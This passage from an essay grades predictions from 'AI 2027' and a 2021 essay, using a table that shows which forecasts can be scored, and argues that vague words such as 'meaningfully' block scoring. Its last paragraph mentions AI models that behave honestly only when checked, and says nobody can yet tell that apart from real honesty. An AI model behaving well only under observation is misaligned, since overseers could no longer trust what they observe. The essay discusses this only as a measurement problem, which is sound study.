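| "AI 2027": revenue, valuation and test scores | Its authors and one outside reader | Revenue ahead; valuation and SWE-bench behind |
| 2021 essay: dated events | Alexander | Two of them came years early |
| **Scorable after rewording** | | |
| AI won't beat trained people at persuasion | Nobody, though one large study bears on it | Open as worded; weaker in spirit |
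| AI won't beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | Nobody | One cup win against it |
| Benchmark saturation by 2027 or 2028 | Nobody | Likely, but "possible" can't fail |
| Unreliable everyday tasks in 2029 | Not due | None |
| No independent discovery by early 2029 | Nobody | Failed if theorems count |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not due | Depends on what counts as a slowdown |
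| **Unscorable for now** | | |
| Whether an AI's good behaviour in the "AI 2027" story is "deep or shallow" | Nobody | None |
| Early 2029 will "look basically like it does today" | Nobody | None |

People can't score the middle group of forecasts because of five ordinary words: "meaningfully", "possible", "reliably", "independently" and "substantial". Each could be replaced with a number or a short rule that both camps could accept without changing their minds about anything else.

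Both camps understand what it means to ask whether a model's good behaviour is deep or shallow, but nobody can yet measure the answer. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that the team marks test scores and revenue strictly, while its claims about alignment stay "essentially unfalsifiable" until something goes badly wrong. Testing those claims would require looking inside a model to tell a real commitment to honesty from a habit of being honest when checked. The reader hopes that research on models' inner workings will eventually make this measurable, but until then nobody can grade the part of the story that most frightens its writers.
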